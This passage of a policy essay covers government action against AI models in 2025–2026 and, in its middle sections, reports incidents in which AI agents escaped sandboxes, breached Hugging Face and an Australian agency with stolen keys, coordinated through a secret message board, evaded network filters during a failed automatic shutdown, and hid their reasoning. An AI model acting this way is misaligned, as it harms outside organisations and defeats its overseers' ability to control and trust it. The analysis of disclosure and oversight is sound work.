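Members of Congress were more cautious. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* reports that Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, agreed that AI hacking was a national security matter but didn't want defenders to lose their tools. Senator Angus King, an independent, doubted the stated reasons for the order because the administration already disliked Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic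 surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick, requesting an answer by 26 June. According to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, they asked what law he had relied on, what tests officials had done, how Anthropic could get the models back and whether other companies might face similar action.

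### Whether the publicity shortened the suspension

The government partly reversed the order on the day the four members had set as their deadline, but there is no sign that their letter caused this. They had asked for an explanation, and the government gave Anthropic partial permission to restore one model. The open letter had demanded the removal of the controls and an open, scientific process for judging such risks. Sixteen days later the controls were gone, but the government was still judging such risks in private.

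The talks also started before the protests, with Anthropic's staff meeting officials almost daily from 12 June, two days before Stamos's letter. Both sides had reasons to settle that didn't depend on the letter. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing, and Rozenshtein thought the government would worry that a long ban might shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out of Claude* reports that investors warned the freeze was giving Chinese open-source companies time to catch up. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) also mentions an international backlash.

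Most of these pressures existed because so many people used the model. Anthropic described a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and customers and foreign governments noticed when it became unavailable. The protests probably made a long suspension more embarrassing, but no official has said they affected the timing, and the technical talks explain it well enough.

Publicity let outsiders examine the order. After Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, lawyers could see that he had cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few named countries but had restricted access for foreigners of every nationality. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government a week later.

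### If nobody had known about the model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China and does not make them public. Kessler told the House committee that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, and that this one had not gone through such a review. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

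Suppose Lutnick had sent the same letter about a model that Anthropic was using only for its own research. No customer would have lost anything. Legion Legaltech would not have known about the model, so it could hardly have sued, and Stamos could not have organised a petition. Only the company's managers, the employees who lost access and any officials who disagreed could have objected.

Anthropic announced the order on the evening it arrived, so the letter evidently didn't stop the company from speaking. But a company that had hidden a model would have to admit the model existed in order to complain publicly, and it might prefer to obey. An employee could still leak the story, but they would risk their job for a model that the public had no reason to care about yet.

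The government might also have had a stronger legal case if the model had been secret. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export control, since they are the technology itself. Foreign employees working on a secret model might handle the weights, while foreign customers using Fable 5 never do. The staff of a secret project are therefore the people most exposed to a lawful order.

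An order of this kind doesn't give the government the model. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, and officials would need some other power to seize or run them. Still, stopping a secret system looks quite feasible, with little or no public objection.

Fable 5 was among the best-known AI models in the world, but that didn't prevent the order either, and the model was off within hours. When a model runs on its owner's servers, public awareness seems to help mainly after a shutdown, when people can ask why the model is gone and demand it back.

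The government can also restrict a model less publicly, by asking the company to hold it back. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) and Reuters reported that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Because OpenAI agreed, the government didn't need an export control. The public knew about the request partly because OpenAI objected to making this the usual procedure. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with officials could have kept quiet and blamed the delay on testing.

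### DeepSeek-R1's sudden fame

Governments could block the Chinese company DeepSeek's service but not its model. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell them, and offered the model free through an app. A week later the app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store. That day the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly 600 billion dollars in market value, as investors wondered whether good AI needed as many chips as they had assumed.

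That day DeepSeek also limited new registrations, blaming "large-scale malicious attacks" on its service. XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, reported that attackers were trying to overwhelm the company's servers with traffic, and that the attacks grew heavier towards the end of the month. It had seen suspected attacks as early as 3 January, more than two weeks before R1's release. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Millions of people trying the app at once may also have caused some of the trouble.

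On 29 January researchers at Wiz, an American cloud security company, announced that they had found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of records, including users' conversations and secret kels for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz had examined DeepSeek's security because the company was suddenly famous, and it found the database within minutes. Wiz told DeepSeek before publishing, and DeepSeek quickly closed the database, but it is not known whether anyone malicious had found it earlier.

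Several governments then restricted the service:

| Government | Date in 2025 | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data |
| Texas | 31 January | Use on state government devices |
| Taiwan | By 3 February | Use by government agencies |
| Australia | 4 February | Use on federal government devices |
| South Korea | 15 February to 28 April | New downloads from app stores |

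Only Italy and South Korea tried to limit use by the general public. When Italy's privacy regulator asked what data DeepSeek collected and where it kept them, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator judged this answer completely insufficient. South Korea's regulator allowed downloads again after the company changed how it handled personal data. People there who already had the app could keep using it while downloads were suspended.

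### Fame, ownership and poor security

Disclosure had little to do with most of DeepSeek's troubles. To flood a server with traffic, attackers need its internet address but no knowledge of the model it runs, so R1's published research paper would not have helped them. The app's popularity more likely explains the heavier attacks, since it made DeepSeek a more attractive target and left its servers with less spare capacity.

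DeepSeek left the database open through carelessness, and an open database would have been just as dangerous at an unknown company. Wiz looked for it because DeepSeek had become famous, and that helped get it fixed. A thief could just as easily have come looking for the same reason, and DeepSeek was lucky if none did.

Chinese ownership mattered most for the bans on government devices, because officials feared that staff would send confidential information to servers in China. But it can't explain every government action. Australia insisted that its ban was about security risk and not the app's country of origin, though this is open to doubt. Italy is a clearer example, because its regulator had acted against ChatGPT, an American product, over similar privacy complaints less than two years earlier.

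Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 on their own cloud services within two weeks of its release, and the governments in the table did not order them to stop. These services used the same weights but did not send users' conversations to DeepSeek. The bans evidently targeted the company that received the data. R1's abilities concerned regulators much less than Fable 5's concerned Lutnick.

Disclosure helped competitors and shook investors. The paper described how DeepSeek had trained the model, and other laboratories began trying to reproduce it within days, which DeepSeek had chosen to accept.

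The causes are harder to separate in Anthropic's case. The administration restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that it was worried about what the models could do, but it sent Anthropic a binding order and OpenAI a request. The quarrel over military use could explain the difference, as could Anthropic's refusal, reported by Politico, to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The timing suggests that release was the immediate cause. The government had known about Mythos Preview since April and had let selected organisations use it, and it intervened only after the general public got a model of the same class.

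### Models that can and cannot be recalled

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because every user depended on servers it controlled. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of chips whose serial numbers inspectors can check. Anthropic's servers were such a chokepoint, even though the company sold a service.

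Governments had no single point at which they could cut off access to R1. The full model has 671 billion parameters and needs expensive computers, but DeepSeek also published six smaller models trained on R1's answers, the smallest of which runs on an ordinary laptop. An Italian company could download R1 and run it on its own computers. DeepSeek would then receive no data, so Italy's order would not restrict that use. A government that wanted to stop R1 would have had to search for copies, which have no serial numbers, or punish people for keeping them.

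This also meant that nobody could repair the copies. In September 2025 CAISI reported that an improved version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, but the gap is too large to explain by bias alone. DeepSeek can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. Anthropic, by contrast, changed Fable 5's safeguards for all its users on the day the model returned.

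Publishing Fable 5's weights would have put the model beyond Lutnick's control. It would also have come close to publishing Mythos 5, since the two are the same model and the classifiers are separate programs that anyone with a private copy could choose not to run. Anthropic also could not have kept its 30-day record of what customers do with Fable 5, which it uses to catch people getting around the safeguards.

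In June, customers discovered the drawback of a model that is easy to recall. A hospital that had built its software around Fable 5 lost access to it on a Friday night for reasons unrelated to the hospital. *Fable's Return and Fallout* predicts that foreign governments will respond by building their own models or turning to less restrictive suppliers. An open-weight model is an obvious choice for anyone who fears another order like this one. Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that Anthropic found could reproduce all of Amazon's demonstration, stayed available while Fable 5 was off.

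## Unreleased models inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

People outside a company can't observe what happens to a model that only its staff use, whereas customers noticed within hours when Fable 5 went offline. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a good deal about their unreleased models in 2026, but a victim, a prime minister and a newspaper each told the public something important before the developer did.

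### A model that published its own result

In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) revealed that the company had paused internal use of the same model because of failures its tests had missed.

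One failure happened during the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's staff told their model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its method on GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

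The leak did little harm because it revealed only a way to train small models faster. But it meant that a competitor's model was using OpenAI's unpublished method before OpenAI explained how the method had leaked.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs, and added a monitor that can pause a session. It then restored limited access. The post is useful to other developers, who will build similar models, and it gives attackers little help. It omits the date of the pause, which would help outsiders judge OpenAI's openness. They know only that they heard about the model's mathematics two months before they heard about its failures.

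OpenAI published the post on 20 July and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access. The same day, it discovered that its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its internal systems. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reports that the company had spotted unusual patterns in its logs but couldn't identify the model behind the agent. It suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. It urged users to replace their passwords and access keys, which they could do without knowing who the attacker was.

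OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach that day, apparently without suspecting its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out that they were responsible. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on part of its own network and began cancelling the access keys involved. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel more keys found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day.

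The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, they used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet from the test environment. They then used further flaws and stolen access keys to enter Hugging Face's systems and get solutions to the test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) dates their activity there to 9–13 July and says it reached five customer datasets. OpenAI's technical report attributes the intrusion mainly to "a highly capable, internal-only research model".

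The remaining details came out in stages. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) contrasted it with OpenAI's much shorter statement. On 5 August, OpenAI revealed at a security conference that the agents had coordinated through a secret message board.

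On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own review. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face. Until then people had believed only one or two agents were involved, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The public waited 41 days after the first announcement to learn the scale of the attack. Some of that time was probably necessary, since about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

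Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to cover only 7 to 13 July. But the agents had been leaving each other messages since May, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of those earlier weeks.

The disclosure of the Hugging Face incident also led Anthropic, a competitor, to review its own records. On 30 July it disclosed three cases found in that review, dating back to April, in which Claude models had reached the internet from misconfigured security tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. A promise to disclose incidents would not have helped in May or June, because Anthropic apparently didn't know there had been any.

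### Eighty-four days

On 18 June, OpenAI agents broke into a Medicare statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that delivers the country's health and social payments. They opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks after that.

Google's Project Zero also keeps software flaws secret from the public for about that long, but it tells the vendor at the start. Services Australia had no such warning, so it couldn't fix the vulnerability, check what the agents had read, or look for other intruders who had used the same route.

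Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked". He said it was reviewing enormous activity logs, working with the affected organisations, and trying to understand the incidents clearly before publishing. That is a reasonable excuse for not telling the public at once, since an early account might be wrong, but a weaker one for not telling the agency, which could have started its own checks after a one-line warning. How weak depends on when OpenAI found the breach in its logs, which the published dates don't show.

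OpenAI moved much faster in July, when it admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent. Two cases can't prove that the publicity explains the difference in speed, but they suggest that victims shouldn't rely on the developer to find and report an intrusion.

On 25 September, OpenAI further disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites and had used several US government websites in ways it hadn't expected. It did not consider these visits to government sites breaches. Nine days earlier, it had promised to investigate and report cases of misalignment. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) counts six cases of concerning behaviour that OpenAI had disclosed in recent weeks.

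Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number may be less alarming than it sounds, because it includes failed attempts and tests in which staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour. Companies also run their models hundreds of thousands of times, so even a low rate can produce many incidents. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in a test that it couldn't complete without escaping. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce 10,500 attempts. Outsiders can't tell how many of the real incidents were serious. They could if the companies published counts by severity, which wouldn't help attackers.

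After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and to stop work automatically if nobody resolved it. On 20 September, a model in training got around its network filters and contacted a public chatbot. The alert came within 15 minutes and someone acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. Training continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI disclosed the failure within about five days and paused training of its most capable models.

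### Two warnings about Astra

OpenAI told the public about one danger before release. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. OpenAI began giving the model to selected organisations on 3 September, so defenders had 27 days' notice. The warning described a general level of ability and no specific flaw, so attackers learned little from it except that the model existed.

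On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. By 17 November, Willison was trying out its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The public therefore got its next model weeks later than planned.

A blank cell in the table below means the date is not publicly known. The delay runs from the day the developer knew, except for Medicare, where it runs from the intrusion on 18 June.

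| Event | Known internally (2026) | Disclosed (2026) | Discloser | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of the long-horizon model | | 20 July | OpenAI | |
| Attack on Hugging Face | | 16 July | Hugging Face | |
| OpenAI's role in that attack | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI | 1 day |
| Intrusions by Claude models | | 30 July | Anthropic | |
| The agents' message board | | 5 August | OpenAI | |
| GPT-6 Astra's possible "critical" hacking ability | | 7 August | OpenAI | |
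| Medicare intrusion, to the government | | 10 September | OpenAI | 84 days |
| Medicare intrusion, to the public | | 24 September | Anthony Albanese | 98 days |
| Failed automatic shutdown | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI | About 5 days |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | | 28 September | Wall Street Journal | |

The blanks make it hard to test Kokotajlo's predicted gap of three to nine months. Also, most of these events are failures, which a company may reveal on a different schedule from its successes.

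### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their best internal models. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

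The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it, which makes it harder for a company to know what it should disclose.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither spokesperson disputed that employees are worried.

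It is hard to know how widespread the worry is. The sources are anonymous, some of the people Mills interviewed work outside the companies, and alarmed employees have more reason than their colleagues to call a journalist. Two dozen people are far too many to dismiss as one disgruntled employee, but their accounts don't show what most of the staff think. The general claim that unreleased models can escape control is better supported, because OpenAI had already admitted it in July and August.

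The report quickly reached Congress. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, saying the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. It adds that shares in Anthropic, which had recently gone public, fell below their offer price for the first time that morning. Nobody has shown that the report caused the fall, but being listed gives a company, and employees who own its shares, another reason to worry about how investors will react to frightening news.

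### Why keeping a model inside does not contain it

Some people at both companies are discussing whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. Companies could then sell narrower products based on those models. This would prevent a good deal of harm by keeping the models away from criminals, which was the reason for withholding GPT-2 and Mythos Preview.

But it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because no outsider used the model. OpenAI's own agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face. Research agents need computers, access keys and sometimes an internet connection to be useful, and a hacking test gives them a reason to look for flaws. If they find a flaw in the sandbox, they can reach the public internet.

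A company can't treat an event as negligible just because it is rare in each run, since the number of runs matters too. Suppose one run in 100,000 ends in an attack on an outsider, and a laboratory does 300,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000, or about 95 per cent. The rate is invented, and the July agents were plainly not independent, since they worked together.

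A model may be more dangerous in the lab than after release. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to break into computer systems can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Customers get those protections, but agents in a hacking test may run without them. OpenAI has since said it will apply its safety benchmarks to models it doesn't release.

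Keeping quiet about a model can protect people from a thief or a rival, who would need to learn about it before acting. But silence doesn't reduce the risk from an AI agent already inside the laboratory, which can act without a public announcement, and it takes away other people's chance to prepare. Hugging Face spent days suspecting the wrong kinds of model because it had no reason to suspect an internal one at OpenAI.

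Keeping a model internal still has advantages. Fewer people can give it dangerous instructions, and the company can switch it off without asking customers, as OpenAI's engineers eventually did on 20 September. However, if companies kept their best models internal permanently, the people at risk from an escaped model would have to trust reports from the company that had let it escape.

### Publishing how training is going

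In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague had just seen evidence that they could train models to reason at large scale. They expected to see machines smarter than people in their lifetimes, and wondered "how to alert people to the significance of this". OpenAI released its first reasoning model more than a year later. That delay is longer than Kokotajlo's guess, but it is measured from an encouraging experiment rather than a working product.

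On 22 November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published something companies usually keep to themselves, a record of how well OpenAI's models do in pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. OpenAI measures the result on text that the model has not seen. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is

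−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Lower scores are better, as with the perplexity scores for GPT-2. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises which abilities appeared at each prediction score. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became transformative at mathematics and hacking. Assuming natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.8 is equivalent to choosing among 2.2 tokens instead of 2.7. This small change in prediction greatly increased what the models could do, and Pachocki admits that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear as models reach 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know which.

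He therefore proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed a limit until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He worries that AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up. Altman backed the proposal, but Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

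Perplexity has serious weaknesses as the basis for a limit. Companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data, so a score of 0.75 at one may not match 0.75 at another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that it measures only pretraining. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although improvements in other stages of training made GPT-5.2 far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Perplexity would probably work better as an early warning within one company, which can compare each new model with its own earlier ones.

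Pachocki acknowledged that competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands, but judged that agreeing on safety measures was more urgent. The graph includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, so rivals can see that OpenAI's pretraining is still improving. This is a reason for concern because developers in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model race harder when they know more about each other's progress.

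But developers can't keep to a common limit if none of them knows how far along the others are. The information is most useful if everyone shares it. If only OpenAI does, it reveals its position without learning its rivals'. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Companies could instead give their scores confidentially to an evaluator such as METR. That would help rivals less and might be enough to enforce a limit, though the public would have to trust the evaluator.

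### When one insider can decide for everyone

Pachocki could publish because his company agreed. The people who spoke to Mills apparently did so without permission, which raises the problem of a secret that many people know and any one of them can reveal.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everybody knows. When each member of a group can act alone, the person with the most favourable view of the action decides for the whole group, even if that view is mistaken. The larger the group, the more likely it is to include someone who is badly wrong.

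Suppose ten insiders know about a dangerous model, and disclosing a certain detail would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 5 per cent chance of mistakenly deciding to disclose it. The chance that none of them discloses it is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. With 100 insiders, that chance is over 99 per cent, even if each of them is careful and sincere.

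Giving everyone a veto produces the opposite error. Suppose disclosure would do more good than harm, and each of the ten has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly opposing it. If one objection can block disclosure, the group will wrongly stay silent about 40 per cent of the time. A company has this problem if its lawyers, security team and chief executive can each stop a warning.

Rules between these extremes do better. If two of the ten must agree before anyone discloses, the chance of a wrongful disclosure falls from 40 per cent to about 9 per cent. If most must agree, it falls to about three in a million. The paper recommends that people in this position talk to each other, or defer to the group's judgement, before acting alone.

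The arithmetic overstates how reliable majorities are, though, because it assumes that people make mistakes independently. Colleagues at an AI company read the same internal reports, hear the same arguments from managers and often own the same shares. If those influences lead everyone to underestimate a danger, a vote among them won't correct the mistake.

Fear can also silence people who have judged correctly. Suppose ten insiders all know that disclosure is right, but each has only a 5 per cent chance of speaking because they expect to lose their jobs. The chance that nobody speaks is then 60 per cent. Telling employees to defer to their colleagues would make disclosure even less likely here.

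How much restraint an insider owes the group also depends on what he would reveal. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, but if an insider wrongly warns that a model is hard to control, the company can publish evidence that it isn't. Mills's sources warned the public that a model was hard to control, and her report contains nothing that would help someone build or steal a model.

### The case for protected whistleblowing

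An employee who is worried about a model must currently either report his concern to managers, who may have reasons to ignore him, or tell a journalist and perhaps reveal something dangerous. Under protected whistleblowing, he can instead take the evidence to someone outside the company who can check it and keep it confidential, and the law prohibits his employer from punishing him.

This reduces both kinds of mistake. Suppose, in the example of the ten insiders, that an outside body would wrongly endorse one false alarm in ten. The chance of a wrongful disclosure then falls from 40 to 4 per cent. If the alarm is justified, and legal protection raises each insider's chance of speaking from 5 to 30 per cent, the chance that at least one speaks rises from 40 to 97 per cent. Even if the outside body wrongly rejected one true alarm in ten, the warning would get through about 87 per cent of the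 time. These numbers are illustrative, but the improvement doesn't depend on their exact values. It comes from making it easier to speak while having someone check before the details become public.

The outside body has to be independent of the project. For the reasons Kokotajlo gave, a channel that leads only to the White House could be worse than none. A better system would let employees go to Congress or an independent regulator as well, and still protect them if they warned the public after those bodies failed to act. Casar's request to hear from the employees fits this approach. Members of Congress can question a named witness in private about the evidence, which they can't do with an anonymous quotation.

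Companies have fair objections to whistleblower protections. An employee may misunderstand a test, and each additional person told the details could leak them. People might also stop writing down their doubts if a colleague could report any remark. Narrow rules can reduce these problems, for example by protecting reports about serious danger but not the publication of model weights or working attacks. Under such rules, a company can still keep trade secrets from competitors, but can't use them as a reason to silence someone who goes to a regulator.

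Whistleblowing can only reveal what some employee already knows. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known before 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so whistleblower protections could not have produced an earlier warning. Better monitoring and deadlines for reporting incidents would be more useful in that case. In the Medicare case, anyone at OpenAI who learned of the intrusion before 10 September could have used a protected channel to tell the Australians sooner.

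## Campaigns to stop an AI system and campaigns to keep one

Kokotajlo expects AI companies to hide their best systems, partly for fear of a public backlash. The protests of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of whether that fear is justified. They were small and aimed mostly at the industry as a whole, and no company is known to have withdrawn a model because of them.

| Date | Campaign | People | Main demand | Response |
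|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Sit-in at OpenAI | Three arrested | Close OpenAI and ban AGI | No comment |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | One main striker at each | Stop developing more powerful AI | None |
| March 2026 | March to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Nearly 200 | Pause if the other companies do | No direct reply |
| 11 July 2026 | March to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 200 to 400 | Pause if the other companies do | No direct reply |
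| 28 July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Over 1,300 signatures | Build the tools for a slowdown | OpenAI supported the aim |
| 19 November 2026 | Rally and blockade at Anthropic | Over 100 | Ban AI that improves itself | Four arrests |
| From 23 November 2026 | Hunger strike at Anthropic | Two | Stop using AI to improve itself | Still going on 2 December |

### What the protesters wanted to stop

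Stop AI made the most radical demands. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that its members demanded that OpenAI close and that AGI be permanently banned. Closing OpenAI would also have ended ChatGPT, but they were objecting to an AI smarter than people, which OpenAI hadn't announced. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Stop AI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter favours civil disobedience, which the campaign group PauseAI doesn't allow.

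In September 2025 Reichstadter held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. The SF Standard (2025) reported that Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London but stopped on medical advice. Neither company responded.

Trazzi then organised two marches in San Francisco. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* put the first at nearly 200 people, and Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. For the second, Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports about 400 people, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports just over 200. Trazzi's group wants the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. Its website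 cites a January interview, given before either march, in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked about a collective pause.

Trazzi's proposal would let people keep using existing systems while companies stopped training larger ones. A company could therefore keep offering a model it had already released, but would have to stop training a larger one. Keeping the new model secret might help the company break the pause unnoticed, but it would not exempt the model.

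### Whether announcements set the protests off

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too risky for general sale, which makes the model a test of whether announcing a dangerous system brings a campaign against it. Trazzi's first march was in March, before the announcement, and his second came three months after it. People at the second march also complained about rents, job losses and environmental damage, and nothing in the coverage suggests that they came because of Mythos Preview.

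The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is more closely connected to a disclosure. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) connect the two events. The breach probably brought the letter some attention and signatures, although a statement with so many names from rival companies may already have been in preparation.

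Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. CNN's headline makes this sound like a demand to slow down at once. The signatories did not ask anyone to switch off OpenAI's model. A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

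In a statement of its own, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help build the means of doing so. No street protest has obtained as much, and this pressure came from employees whom the companies can't easily replace. But OpenAI did not commit in the statement to stopping anything. It paused some training that summer, which Sam Altman said the breach had forced it to do.

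The protests of 19 November, Anthropic's first day on the stock market, were against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human involvement. At the first rally, Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, called for an end to it. According to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, members of Stop AI then sat down in front of the entrance. The building's owner asked the police to remove them, and officers arrested four people and released them with citations.

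The companies' fear has some support here, because Anthropic had given the protesters material. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* notes that in September the company said Claude was writing 90 per cent of its own code. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* adds that Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised would be unsafe. A company that said nothing about automating its research would have been harder to protest against. However, Coxon and Kokotajlo had worked at AI companies, so silence towards the public would not have stopped them from objecting.

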